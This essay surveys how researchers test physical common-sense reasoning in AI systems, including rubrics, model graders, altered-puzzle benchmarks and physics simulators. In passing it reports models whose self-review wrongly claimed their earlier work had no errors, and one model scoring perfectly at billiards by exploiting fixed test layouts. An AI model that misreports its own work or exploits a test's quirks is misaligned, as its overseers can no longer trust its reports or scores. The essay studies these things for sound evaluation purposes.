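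The state of a machine is still a good score for reading in some ways, because it doesn't depend on anyone's wording and a system can't set an oven correctly just by producing plausible text. But the simulators check the knobs and doors rather than whether the bread is heated. CheckManual requires the steps in the listed order, so a system that sets the time before the temperature may fail even though the bread would come out just as hot. Success also doesn't show which part of the job required physical common sense. The manual supplies the arbitrary facts, such as which knob is which, but a system needs common sense for whatever the manual's author thought too obvious to print, such as that the bread won't go in while the door is shut. A score that separated common sense from using the manual's facts would be closer to what Davis had in mind.

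Assembly instructions would allow a stricter check, because most mistakes are visible in the finished object. An inspector can see that a shelf is upside down or a chair wobbles without having watched the assembly. A laboratory textbook could be used in much the same way, by giving a system the instructions for an experiment and checking whether the gas ends up in the beaker. But Davis found that the spatial relations in his chemistry assignments were mostly very simple, such as one thing being inside another, or else precise enough to leave little to work out. A robot could follow many such instructions correctly without needing an inference as hard as the one about the cat on the basket.

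## Written explanations instead of chosen answers

The second task on Davis's list is the essay answer, in which a system has to explain something in full sentences. For example, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Dialectical language model evaluation*, asked ChatGPT what happens if you pick up one end of a metal chain, such as a ship's anchor chain, and walk away. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, correctly answered that the rest of the chain follows because the loops are linked together. But it also said that the links stretch, making the chain longer and thinner, which would happen with plasticine but not with an anchor chain.

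If the question had only asked whether the rest of the chain follows, ChatGPT would have got full marks. A marker who has the whole answer can use a rubric, a written list of points that an open-ended answer must contain to earn marks. A rubric for this question might give one mark for the outcome (the rest follows) and one for the cause (each link pulls the next), and take one off for any false claim about what the chain does. ChatGPT would then get one out of two, losing a mark for saying that the chain stretches. The marker would have to notice that error without the rubric's help, because few people listing likely mistakes would think of a stretching anchor chain. Nor can the rubric require an answer to say that the links keep their length, since a sensible person wouldn't bother to write that.

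Explanations can also reveal assumptions. When Cohn and Hernández-Orallo asked more about the chain, ChatGPT assumed the chain was a closed loop. It kept this assumption even for an anchor chain, which it described as attached to the ship at one end and the anchor at the other.

People give right answers for wrong reasons too. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) took three multiple-choice questions from a standard physics survey and had more than 1,100 university students answer them in writing. In one question, a bullet bounces off a steel block, another lodges in a wooden block, and students have to say which block moves faster. The steel block does, because reversing a bullet gives a block a harder push than stopping it. One student chose the steel block but reasoned that momentum isn't conserved when a bullet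 sticks in wood. In fact, momentum is conserved, though some of the energy of motion is lost. Savage and Rebello give one mark for the claim, one for the reasoning and an overall mark that requires both, so this student would get only the mark for the claim.

The most common mistake on this question, in about a third of all answers, was misusing the difference between collisions where things bounce and collisions where they stick. The categories came from a language model, GPT-4o, and someone else might have divided up the mistakes differently. But none of the wrong options in the original question covered this mistake, so a multiple-choice test couldn't have found it.

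### Project Halo's three chemists

In the early 2000s, Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams to build programs that could answer questions from Advanced Placement chemistry, which American high-school students take for college credit. This was the pilot for Project Halo. Each team had four months to turn 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into facts and rules a program could reason with. The programs then had to answer 100 new questions, half of them multiple choice, and explain every answer in English. One open question asked why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water doesn't. The teams translated the questions into formal languages under outside supervision, so the programs didn't have to read them in English.

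Three chemistry professors marked all the work, giving up to one point for each answer and up to one for its explanation. They worked separately and did not try to agree on standards, according to *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, a summary by the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group, which helped build one of the programs. That program, built by a team led by the research institute SRI, came first with 49% for answers and 36% for explanations. Ontoprise's program got 44% and 32%, and Cycorp's got 37% and 24%.

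All three professors ranked the programs in the same order, but they agreed less about individual explanations. Each gave SRI's program 35 out of 50 for its multiple-choice answers. For its explanations on the hardest open questions, they gave it 9, 6 and 10 out of 38. The three seem to have wanted different things from an explanation, since the professor who gave SRI's program the fewest marks for answers gave it the most for explanations. The Texas group attributed the differences to easy and hard grading, but that can't be the only cause.

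The professors clearly wanted short explanations. Some explanations from Cycorp's program ran to more than 16 pages. The professors rarely found fault with the chemistry, but they took marks off because trivial steps made it hard to follow. SRI's program did better partly because it filled in sentence templates that a person had written in advance. Nothing in the program checked that a template matched the rule it was supposed to describe, so the explanation score partly measured how well the template's author wrote. The professors also rarely gave points for a good explanation of a wrong answer, so the explanation mark wasn't independent of the answer mark.

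In his funding proposal *Automating Commonsense Reasoning for Elementary Physical Science*, Davis praised Halo's evaluation as unusually careful but explained why he wouldn't use it for his own project. His best example was Ontoprise's program, which stored a chemical reaction, such as hydrogen and oxygen forming water, only as a relation between two sides of an equation. It didn't record that one side comes later, so it couldn't infer that after the reaction water is available and the hydrogen and oxygen are gone. Even weak chemistry students know this, and the exam apparently never tested it.

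Davis had looked closely at only one of the three programs, so his objection counts against only that one. It is still a serious objection, and requiring explanations didn't resolve it, because a program only has to explain what it is asked about. Experts can mark explanations well enough to rank programs, but they can't find gaps that the questions don't cover. The pilot's organizers had also chosen topics that avoided spatial and common-sense reasoning.

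### A researcher's own judgement

For his own project, Davis planned to write several hundred questions about variants of laboratory set-ups and judge the results himself. He warned against taking the resulting numbers very seriously, partly because he would be both building the system and marking it.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo were in a better position because they were marking other people's systems, but they also wrote the questions and judged the answers themselves. Their dialogues include rotating letters, fitting a trophy into a case and toy cars passing behind a sofa. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each through two interfaces, and Google's Bard. For nearly 50 questions, they marked the answer and the explanation separately as right, wrong or half right.

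Bard and GPT-4 each got 30 answers fully right, so they would look equally good on answers alone. But Bard gave only 17 fully correct explanations, while GPT-4, used through its API, gave 30. This comparison is rough because some answers came with no explanation to mark.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo described the marks as their own opinion. They recorded two different marks where they were unsure, and used half marks only to give some value to answers that were neither right nor wrong. One of their examples, the gardener's plant from Davis's 1998 article, shows how markers could disagree. GPT-3.5 explained well why tying the plant to a stake helps. They then asked whether this would work with a string shorter than the distance between the plant and the stake, and GPT-3.5 replied that the support might be inadequate because a tight string could bend or break the stem. They objected that it had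 missed the essential point, which is that such a string couldn't support the plant at all. That's a fair criticism, but a gardener could pull the plant over until the string reached, which would bend the stem, so another marker might have been more generous.

The totals also don't reliably measure how often the systems fail, because Cohn and Hernández-Orallo were looking for failures and often chose the next question based on something GPT-3.5 had just got wrong. These systems are now nearly four years old, so the dialogues are more useful as an example of how to question a system than as evidence about current ones.

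### Rubrics and model graders

A rubric makes marking less dependent on one person's opinion. A model grader, which is a language model used to mark another system's open-ended answers, makes marking cheap. The science writer Susan Curtis reported that Chen and Wan paid about $5 for marks and feedback on 100 student responses. If the marks are good, the extra effort Davis expected essay answers to require is no longer much of an obstacle at that price.

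Savage and Rebello used GPT-4o to grade the answers and had one person mark 231 of them as a check. On the three questions, GPT-4o rated 33%, 27% and 45% of all the answers fully correct, and the person rated 34%, 30% and 45% of the sample fully correct. Similar totals could hide a lot of disagreement about individual students, so Cohen's kappa is more useful here. It was between 0.65 and 0.89, which is good agreement for explanations, but with only one human marker we can't tell how well two people would have agreed.

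*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks given by five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with those given by human markers. It measured how far the marks differed and used a rank correlation to measure how similarly the models and humans ordered the answers. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

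The models did well at marking answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. When they had the official solution, their marks had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with the human marks. They were off by an average of 6.5% to 11.2% of the available marks, while a single human marker differed from the majority of three by about 5%. The human figure is slightly too low, because each marker had a vote in the majority. Most questions were worth only one or two marks, so few of the answers were really essays. An older AI system wrote all the answers, and students might make mistakes that are harder to mark.

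Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models false solutions, for instance with the main number doubled or its sign flipped. The average error rose to between 22% and 38%, mostly because the models gave almost no credit to correct answers that didn't match the solution. They evidently relied more on the solution than on the physics. This would matter in practice because Sous found many faulty answer keys in physics benchmarks.

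The results were different for real essays. Yeadon and colleagues used 275 short essays on subjects such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics, grouped into 55 scripts of five. Without examples, the models marked more harshly than people and differed a lot from one another. When they were given example scripts with marks, their average error fell from between 10 and 25 marks out of 100 to between 3 and 6. Two human markers typically differed by almost 7, so the models now seemed better than people. But they still couldn't put the scripts in the same order as the human markers. Most scripts averaged in the 60s, so a grader could get close to the human marks by giving every script about 65.

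The human markers couldn't agree on an order either. Their average rank correlation with each other was 0.05, so the models had hardly any human order to match. Markers would probably agree more about explanations of physical common sense. Why a plant needs a stake has a fairly definite answer, unlike most questions in the philosophy of physics, and a marker can list the steps a good explanation should contain.

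It isn't clear how detailed that list should be. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) credits detailed rubrics for much of its strong agreement with official marks, but Yeadon and colleagues cite an earlier study of a thermodynamics exam in which finer rubrics made AI grading less accurate. Having no rubric at all seems worse. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), even with a marking scheme, several older models gave high marks to solutions that a person would have scored near zero. Without the scheme, the grades no longer separated good work from bad, though models built for step-by-step reasoning did better. The researchers suspect that giving the models many solutions to mark at once caused part of the problem.

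### Improvising with everyday objects

None of these exams requires much everyday knowledge. *MacGyver* (2023) is closer to what Davis wanted. It contains 1,683 problems in which someone has to improvise with whatever is at hand, such as by using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. The researchers gave the problems to people as well as to models such as GPT-4. Someone has to judge whether each solution would work, because a good one may be missing from any answer key written in advance.

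*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) includes instructions for human judges, who read a problem and a solution and answer yes or no to whether the solution is feasible, safe and effective. A solution that solves only part of the problem doesn't count as effective. Judges mustn't mark a solution down just because it sounds strange or complicated. The instructions are sensible on the whole but inconsistent about who is supposed to carry out the solution. Judges must imagine a well-trained person who takes precautions, but they must also call a solution infeasible if an average person couldn't carry it out.

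The readers also judge the solutions without trying them. They can easily miss a knot that would slip or a plank that would snap, particularly when the solution is confidently written, so at least a sample of the solutions would be worth testing.

Other researchers use models as graders, but their scales measure different things. The scale in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) runs from 1 to 5 and covers only whether the solution works. An answer drops to 4 for minor gaps or unstated assumptions, to 3 for a flaw that someone could still fix, and to 1 if it is wrong about whether the problem can be solved at all. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) adds up five points. The first four are for using the available objects properly and solving the problem. The fifth is for a complete, well-organized and clear explanation, so two plans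 that would work equally well can get different marks.

*CreativityBench* (2026) separately scores whether a solution uses only the objects provided. If the problem lists a rope, a plank and a brick, an answer that uses a pulley gets 1 out of 5. This check is useful because inventing a missing tool is an easy way to make a bad plan sound good. But if every listed object is portable, an answer that uses the ground as the pivot for a lever gets only 3. Anyone with common sense would assume that there is ground to stand on, so the rule penalizes the sort of unstated knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

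*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) has the grader compare two solutions on points such as feasibility and realistic use of the objects, instead of scoring each one. The grader is told to ignore how closely the wording matches the reference answer. Comparing solutions avoids arguments about what deserves a 3 or a 4, but the better of the two may still not work.

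### Marks for good writing

The main objection to essay answers is that a system may earn marks by writing well about something it doesn't understand. Language models are very good at producing text that sounds like an explanation, and a grader without a rubric may give it high marks. Storks and colleagues avoided this problem in TRIP by not asking for an essay, but this means a system can't explain in its own way.

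One way to check the reasoning in a written answer is to mark each step. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PhysElite* on 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. Three AI models, used as graders, split each response into its main steps and gave each step a full mark, half a mark or nothing. The response didn't have to follow the official solution, so a valid but unusual method could still earn marks.

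Every model scored higher on steps than on final answers. Grok 4.2 had the highest answer score of any model, 33.7%, and scored 47.6% on steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest step score, 49.6%, but scored 28.1% on answers. A group of prize-winning school students scored 48.5% on answers and 65.2% on steps. The models' answer scores are surprisingly low given the gold-level results on other olympiad tests, and errors in the official answers may account for some of the difference.

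Step scores show that responses with wrong answers often contain some correct physics, but they may also reward the writing itself. Because the steps are taken from the response, many easy, correct steps can make up for one that ruins the argument. The three graders, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also marked their own responses. Xu and colleagues averaged the three marks and had experts grade 800 responses as a check, but excluding each model from grading its own responses would have been better.

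Follow-up questions test understanding more directly because a system has to use what it has just explained. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo asked GPT-3.5 what makes something a handle. It gave a good description, but they were not very impressed because its training text probably contained many definitions. They then asked whether a blunt cone would work as a drawer handle. GPT-3.5 answered that it would, with the narrow end pointing outwards, although a hand would slip off a cone mounted that way. When they suggested turning the cone around, it replied that this might give a better grip, but that the user would then have to push the handle inwards to open the drawer.

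The questioner has to be careful not to give the answer away. In another dialogue, a book couldn't stand upright in a bookcase because "it" was too small, and GPT-3.5 took "it" to be the book. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo asked whether the book wouldn't fit only if it was too big. GPT-3.5 agreed and explained why, but when they repeated the original question, it gave the same wrong answer as before. If they had stopped after the hint, they might have thought that it understood. (They admit that a very small book might also fall over, but GPT-3.5 was talking about whether it would fit.)

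This kind of questioning takes a lot of human time, and each system may end up with a different test. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo suggested preparing a branching set of questions in advance, though they expected the replies to be hard to foresee. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) used a simpler method for detective stories. They reveal the evidence a little at a time, ask for written answers, and use an automated grader that they checked against human assessors. Over nine months of 2025, the models they tested rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. Detective stories require little physics, but the same method could work for a physical situation, with the system having to revise its explanation as each new detail is revealed.

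Some follow-up questions need hardly any judgement to mark. After GPT-3.5 had explained how a chain works, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo asked how many other links the last link is connected to. It replied that this depends on the chain's design, but the correct answer is one.

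## Questions about altered versions of a physical situation

In the third task on Davis's list, someone describes a physical situation, changes a detail and asks what happens now. For example, they might turn a cone-shaped drawer handle around and ask whether it still works. Davis had already argued for such variants in 1998, when he compared them with the other ways people can show that they understand the gardener's staked plant.

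He thought an explanation was weaker evidence because, if a test covers only a few plans, a programmer can write the explanations in advance or write a narrow program that produces them. Carrying out a plan is mostly a problem of robotics, such as seeing the string and grasping it, and in practice these difficulties far outweigh the reasoning. Adapting a plan does show understanding, but it can take unusual ingenuity.

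Anyone who understands a physical situation should be able to say something about how a small change would affect it, without any ingenuity, and there are far too many possible changes for a programmer to prepare for them all. Davis illustrated this with baking cookies, where the surface might be covered with sand, the rolling pin might be square or the cutter might be bigger than the dough. He also used an experiment in which the experimenter moves a baby bottle from boiling water into ice water, and the amount of water it sucks in shows how much the air inside has shrunk. If the bottle were opaque, the air would shrink just as much, but the experimenter couldn't see how much water had entered.

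### Eleven changes to a piston

Davis gave a more orderly list in the funding proposal for his project. It starts from a cylinder of gas that is closed at one end and has a tight-fitting piston at the other. If you push the piston in, the gas pressure rises, and if you let go, the gas pushes the piston back. Davis listed 11 changes to this set-up without giving the answers. Most are easy to work out if you assume that the cylinder stands upright with the piston on top.

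| Change | Does the behaviour change? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The piston has a small dent or bump | Hardly | It still seals the cylinder |
| A small hole runs through the piston from top to bottom | Yes | Gas leaks out and the piston sinks |
| A small hole in the piston has both ends on the bottom | Hardly | The hole leads back into the same gas, so nothing escapes |
| The cylinder gets narrower further in | Yes | The piston jams |
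| The cylinder gets wider further in | Yes | A gap opens around the piston as it moves in, and gas escapes |
| The far end of the cylinder is open | Yes | Gas flows out of the end, so pressure doesn't build up |
| Liquid replaces the gas | Yes | Liquid barely compresses, so the piston hardly moves |
| The cylinder lies on its side | Slightly | The weight of the piston no longer presses on the gas |

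The two questions about a hole in the piston are the best on the list. They differ by only a few words, and a system that has learned to associate holes with leaks will get one right and the other wrong.

A hole in the side of the cylinder is trickier because the answer depends on where the hole is. If it is above the piston, it makes no difference. If it is below, gas escapes until the piston sinks far enough to cover the hole and trap the rest.

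Davis planned to answer such questions with a simplified physics in which solids are perfectly rigid, liquids can't be compressed and friction is the same between any two solids. This simplification is enough for the questions on this list, but not for a question about a rubber piston. The lack of measurements in the questions was a harder problem. An ordinary physics simulator needs exact shapes, but "a small hole" fits countless different pistons. Davis wanted a program that could draw conclusions from descriptions as loose as the ones people normally use, such as "the piston fits tightly".

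He admitted that his choice of variants was arbitrary. He also did not plan to keep the variants he would use to build the system separate from those he would test it on, so a good score might only have shown that he had prepared for his own questions.

### How to crack an egg

Other researchers did try to solve one of Davis's problems. He contributed it in 1997 to *Problem Page*, Miller and Morgenstern's collection of challenges for people who write out common-sense knowledge in logic. In the problem, a cook cracks a raw egg on the edge of a glass bowl and pulls the shell apart over the bowl. The contents fall in with the yolk unbroken, and the cook is left holding the two halves of the shell. The task is to write down enough knowledge to infer this result from the cook's actions.

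Each variant changes one detail of the situation. If the bowl is made of loose-leaf paper, it will probably give way before the egg cracks. If the egg is hard-boiled, the shell cracks but nothing runs out. If the cook uses a coconut instead of an egg, the bowl is more likely to break than the coconut. If the bowl is upside down, the egg still cracks but ends up on the table.

Miller and Morgenstern accept a solution only if it handles a wide range of variants as well as the original problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this property elaboration tolerance, meaning how easily a formal account absorbs changes. For example, an account is tolerant if a researcher can make the egg hard-boiled just by adding that its contents are solid, without rewriting the rules about cracking. Miller and Morgenstern also warn on their page that anyone who finds a problem easy should be suspicious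 of their own solution.

Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published a paper on the egg problem. *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems* (Johnston and Williams, 2007) reports that all three used action calculi, logics for stating what is true before and after an action. In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, Shanahan complained that researchers kept inventing logics but rarely used them to describe anything. Morgenstern found it hard to describe in logic how a liquid flows from an egg into a bowl.

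Davis thought the three papers made many interesting observations, but he called them preliminary studies. He thought a complete treatment was hardly feasible, because cracking an egg involves too many kinds of physical interaction. The shell is brittle, the contents are partly liquid, the bowl is rigid, and the fingers have to pull without crushing. A full account would need a theory of each of these, and the versions with the coconut and the paper bowl would need additional theories.

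Johnston and Williams used simulation instead. They modeled an eggshell as 60 small masses connected by 90 springy joins that snap when stretched too far. Cracks then appear and spread without any rule about cracks. They could model a chocolate egg by changing the shell's material and deleting the yolk and white.

They claimed greater elaboration tolerance than the logical accounts had. This is plausible for a change such as turning the bowl upside down, since the equations stay the same. But they acknowledged that elaboration tolerance had no standard measure, and their main evidence was a picture of a shell cracked after falling onto a table. The simulation also needs exact positions and strengths, so it can't do the reasoning from loose descriptions that Davis wanted. A simple measure would have been the number of listed variants each account got right without being rewritten.

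### Scoring each variant or the whole set

A marker who does count variants has to decide whether to score each one separately or give credit only when a system gets the whole set right. Suppose a system gets 90% of single variants right. If its errors are independent, it has about a 31% chance (0.9^11) of getting all 11 piston questions right. A system that guesses whether the behaviour changes will, on average, get half of the single variants right but all 11 only once in 2,048 tries.

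Errors usually aren't independent because one gap in knowledge can affect several answers. A system that doesn't know that gas escapes through holes will probably fail most of the questions about leaks. If a system with 90% accuracy gets every variant wrong in a tenth of the sets and none wrong in the others, its set score is also 90%. But 90% accuracy means an average of 1.1 mistakes per set of 11, so the system could instead make at least one mistake in every set and have a set score of zero. Researchers therefore can't work out the set score from the accuracy on single variants and have to measure it.

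The score on single variants estimates how often a system is right about a change picked at random. The set score estimates how often it is right about every listed change to a situation, which is closer to what Davis meant by understanding. However, longer lists are harder to pass, as longer appliance procedures were.

Set scores are also very sensitive to faulty answer keys. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, about 28% of sets of 11 will contain at least one wrong answer, and a flawless system will score only about 72%. This is a real concern because Sous found many errors in physics benchmarks. Reporting both scores would be sensible, as would scoring pairs such as the two holes in the piston separately.

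*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes an existing benchmark, ABench-Physics, that turns a physics problem into a series of variants and gives credit only if a model gets all of them right.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar kind of scoring, and its results show how errors cluster in practice. The model reads a description of a grid of about 250 cells and a list of events, such as pieces sliding until they hit an obstacle, and has to give the entire final grid with every cell correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 95% of grids right after one event and 13% after 64. If each event had carried a separate 5% risk of ruining the answer, the model would have got only about 4% right after 64. Some sequences are evidently easier than others, and later events can also erase a mistake.

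The same study shows that all-or-nothing scoring can miss large differences between models. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 got a similar share of grids exactly right. But on 84 grids that both got wrong, Kimi typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax 67. The grids are abstract, so these results are useful for thinking about scoring but are weak evidence about physical common sense.

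### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Most recent tests of this kind alter famous puzzles rather than situations involving gardens or pistons. The original puzzle probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model may give the old answer even though the question has changed. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses well-known logic puzzles that people edited slightly to make the answers trivial. One of the originals is about 100 lockers and requires some number theory. The edited version requires none, but Google's Gemini gave the same answer, 10, to both.

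The people who wrote these puzzles had instructions to check that large models still got them wrong. As with Cohn and Hernández-Orallo's dialogues, the failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often models fail in general.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) includes both altered puzzles and "mirror image" versions, which have small wording changes meant to steer the model towards the right answer. If a model solves the mirror image but not the ordinary altered puzzle, it probably has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it.

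An example from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) is closer to everyday knowledge. In Fibonacci's original puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the reader has to work out how many rabbits there will be. In the variant, the first pair is permanently infertile. One model, answering without lengthy reasoning, correctly answered that the population wouldn't grow. A model trained to reason step by step rejected this reading as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and gave the usual growth as its answer.

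Davis had put almost the same inference on the *Problem Page* in 1997. If you start with six rabbits of the same sex, none of them pregnant, you will never have more than six. The reasoning model had very likely learned that infertile rabbits don't breed. Its error came from the assumption, encouraged by exam questions, that nobody would ask such an easy question.

*BrainBench* (2026) has results for newer models, grouped by the kind of catch in the question. Its category for implicit physical constraints was one of the two hardest, with an average score of 40%. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini got none of these questions right, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the category, got 73%. The category for naive physics errors was much easier. The average score was 73%, and Opus 4.6 got 93%. Models therefore seem to have more trouble with physical facts that a question leaves unstated than with avoiding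 plain physics mistakes.

The averages understate what recent models can do because they include older and smaller models. The individual scores are also imprecise. They differ in steps of about seven points, which suggests that each is based on about 15 answers. If so, the difference between 73% and 93% is only three answers.

### Changed laws of physics

Some researchers change a law of nature rather than an object, so that a remembered answer will be wrong. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) scores responses to such questions from 0 to 3. A model gets 3 for correctly applying the new law and explaining what follows from it, 2 for trying to use the law but making a serious mistake, and 1 for mostly falling back on real physics. It gets 0 if it refuses to answer, gives an irrelevant answer or objects that the premise is impossible. The scale is useful because it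 distinguishes a model that reasons badly about the change from one that ignores it.

Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds with invented or outdated physics. In one, force equals mass times velocity rather than mass times acceleration. A cart there stops as soon as you stop pushing it, and pushing twice as hard makes it go twice as fast. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, which appears in training data mostly as a theory that turned out to be wrong. The third, Decay World, changes the laws in four areas of physics at once.

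The model first reads 10 to 12 descriptions, in everyday language, of what happens in the world and works out rules that explain them. It then rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, uses them to predict what happens in new situations, and finally checks its work for errors. Each stage takes place in a new session, so only the model's written answers carry over.

A run passed only if its first three stages all passed. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. These figures are low partly because the scoring was all-or-nothing.

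In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether something would go up or down, but they often got the size of the change wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. Davis had pointed out that exact numbers rarely matter in everyday situations like the gardener's, so a score of zero overstates the failure for his purposes. But reverting to ordinary physics is much the same mistake as giving the old answer to an altered puzzle, and the models were bad at noticing it. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an earlier error, the model's review wrongly reported that there was none.

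A Claude model and a GPT model marked the answers, and a person checked the runs on which the two disagreed too much. Zhang found that graders reliable in one world weren't necessarily reliable in another. This makes sense, since a grader also has to apply the invented law.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lets the model run its own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with strange forces. Some of the worlds also contain invisible particles. The model sets the starting positions and speeds of test particles, observes how they move, and then submits an explanation and a program that predicts new movements. To pass, it needs an accurate program and an explanation that scores at least 90% on a rubric written by experts.

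The strongest of the 11 models passed about half of the worlds, and they regularly failed when they had to discover something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions wasn't the one with the best explanations, so the two requirements measure different things. But these are problems for a physicist, and many people with good common sense would fail all of them. The results are therefore better evidence about scientific reasoning than about the kind of understanding Davis had in mind.

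### Puzzles in which the system has to act

In a simulated puzzle, the system chooses an action and the simulator shows whether it worked. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 collections of physical reasoning tasks. The closest to Davis's idea is Virtual Tools, where the player drops one of three objects into a scene to get a ball to its target. Twelve of its levels come in pairs, with one level a slightly changed copy of the other.

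Most of the puzzles in other collections vary only in their layout. In PHYRE, the player places a ball so that two other objects end up touching. It has 25 basic designs, each with 100 versions that differ in the positions and sizes of objects. On a score from 0 to 100% that rewards solving puzzles in few attempts, the main learning program got 77% on new versions of designs it had trained on and 37% on new designs. It had evidently learned a good deal that applied only to the designs it had trained on.

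Xue, Pinto and colleagues looked at this difference more carefully in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (2021), using a research copy of the game Angry Birds. The player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs, often by making something roll, fall or slide into them. They wrote 75 templates for 15 kinds of physical situation and generated 100 levels from each template. The same general rule, such as rolling a round object into the pig, solves all templates for the same kind of situation.

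In the test of local generalization, a program trained on 80% of the levels from one template and was tested on the rest. In the test of broad generalization, it trained on some of the templates for a situation and was tested on the others. Four learning programs passed between about 24% and 33% of levels in the local test but only 9% to 14% in the broad one. Three programs with hand-written strategies, all past champions of an Angry Birds competition for AI, passed about 15% in the local test. In the broad test, these three did almost twice as well as the learning programs.

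The benchmark also has a single score, modelled on IQ. For 13 of the situations (the two simplest don't count), Xue and colleagues subtracted the average human pass rate from the program's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the human pass rates, which measures how much people differed. They averaged these 13 values to get Z, and defined the score as

Phy-Q score = 100 + 100 × Z / |Z for random shooting|.

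An average person therefore scores 100 and a program that shoots at random scores 0. The best program scored 14, and one that always aimed straight at the pigs scored −2.

The volunteers, who weren't experienced players, passed nearly every level within five attempts and needed 1.86 attempts on average. The learning programs had only one attempt per test level, so the comparison wasn't equal. But the programs had trained on many similar levels, and the volunteers' extra attempts wouldn't explain most of such a large gap.

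In *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), the game changes partway through. Eight changes combine with five of the Phy-Q situations to make 40 tests. A program first plays up to 40 normal levels and then 40 with the change. Some changes affect the physics, such as reversing gravity or making wooden balls magnetic. Another just gives an object a new colour. The team designed the levels so that the old solution no longer works and the player can't avoid the change.

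People adapted quickly to the changes. With gravity reversed, they passed 92% of the last two of their four changed levels, while the best program, which shot at random, passed 3% of its last 20. When the slingshot was on the other side of the screen, people passed 97% and every program failed every level.

These zeros are weak evidence that the learning programs failed to understand the changes. The programs aimed with a tool that calculates the bird's path under normal conditions, and its results were wrong once gravity had changed or the slingshot had moved. A program could therefore have understood upside-down gravity perfectly and still missed. The two best learning programs did much better when the tool still worked. With magnetic balls, they passed 75% and 72% of their last 20 levels, compared with 69% for people, although the programs had far more practice and the researchers told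 them when the change came.

All of those programs are now old. *DeepPHY*, by Xu, Bu and colleagues, tested 17 vision-language models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, in six simulated environments. It replaced fine control with short lists of options. In PHYRE, for instance, the model picks one of 25 squares and one of five sizes for its ball. It gets several attempts and can see what went wrong in the earlier ones.

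| Environment | Random actions | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, within 10 attempts | 8% | 23% | not given |
| I-PHYRE (removing blocks at the right time), within 10 attempts | 63% | 82% | not given |
| Billiards, within 15 attempts | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Angry Birds | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| Cut the Rope (swinging a sweet to its target) | 11% | 26% | 41% |

The success rates only make sense when compared with the column for random actions. Random choices succeed 63% of the time in I-PHYRE, so a success rate of 82% is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the 17 models did no better than random choices overall, and every model solved fewer than 4% of the PHYRE puzzles on its first attempt.

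The perfect score in billiards is misleading too. GPT-4o mini always hit the ball as hard as possible along the most direct line to a pocket, which happened to work because the test's layouts didn't change between attempts. Xu and colleagues found no sign that any model planned where the white ball would end up, which is most of the skill in billiards. Moving the balls slightly and scoring each layout together with its variants would probably have shown that the strategy only worked on particular layouts.

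Asking the models to predict the result of each action before taking it helped a little in some simple tasks but often made performance worse in harder ones. Models sometimes correctly described what had to happen, then chose an action that didn't make it happen. This could be a failure of physical reasoning or just difficulty turning a good idea into a square number and a ball size. Davis warned in 1998 that carrying out a plan introduces such problems, and a simulator removes only some of them.

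The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do.

### Ambiguous variants and published ones

Changing a detail can leave a question with more than one reasonable answer, as with the hole in the side of the cylinder. Someone who says the answer depends on whether the hole is above or below the piston understands the situation better than someone who just says the gas leaks. A grader can't give credit for this if the answer key has only "changes" and "doesn't change", so such questions need a written answer or a more exact description of the situation.

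*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* found that some of its altered puzzles had several plausible answers, so it added instructions such as to find the simplest valid solution. These instructions remove the ambiguity, but they also hint that the puzzle is easier than it looks, which the model is supposed to notice on its own. It would be better to give the variants to people first and keep only those on which nearly everyone agrees. Simulators avoid the ambiguity because an exact starting position has only one outcome, but exact positions replace the loose descriptions that make Davis's questions hard.

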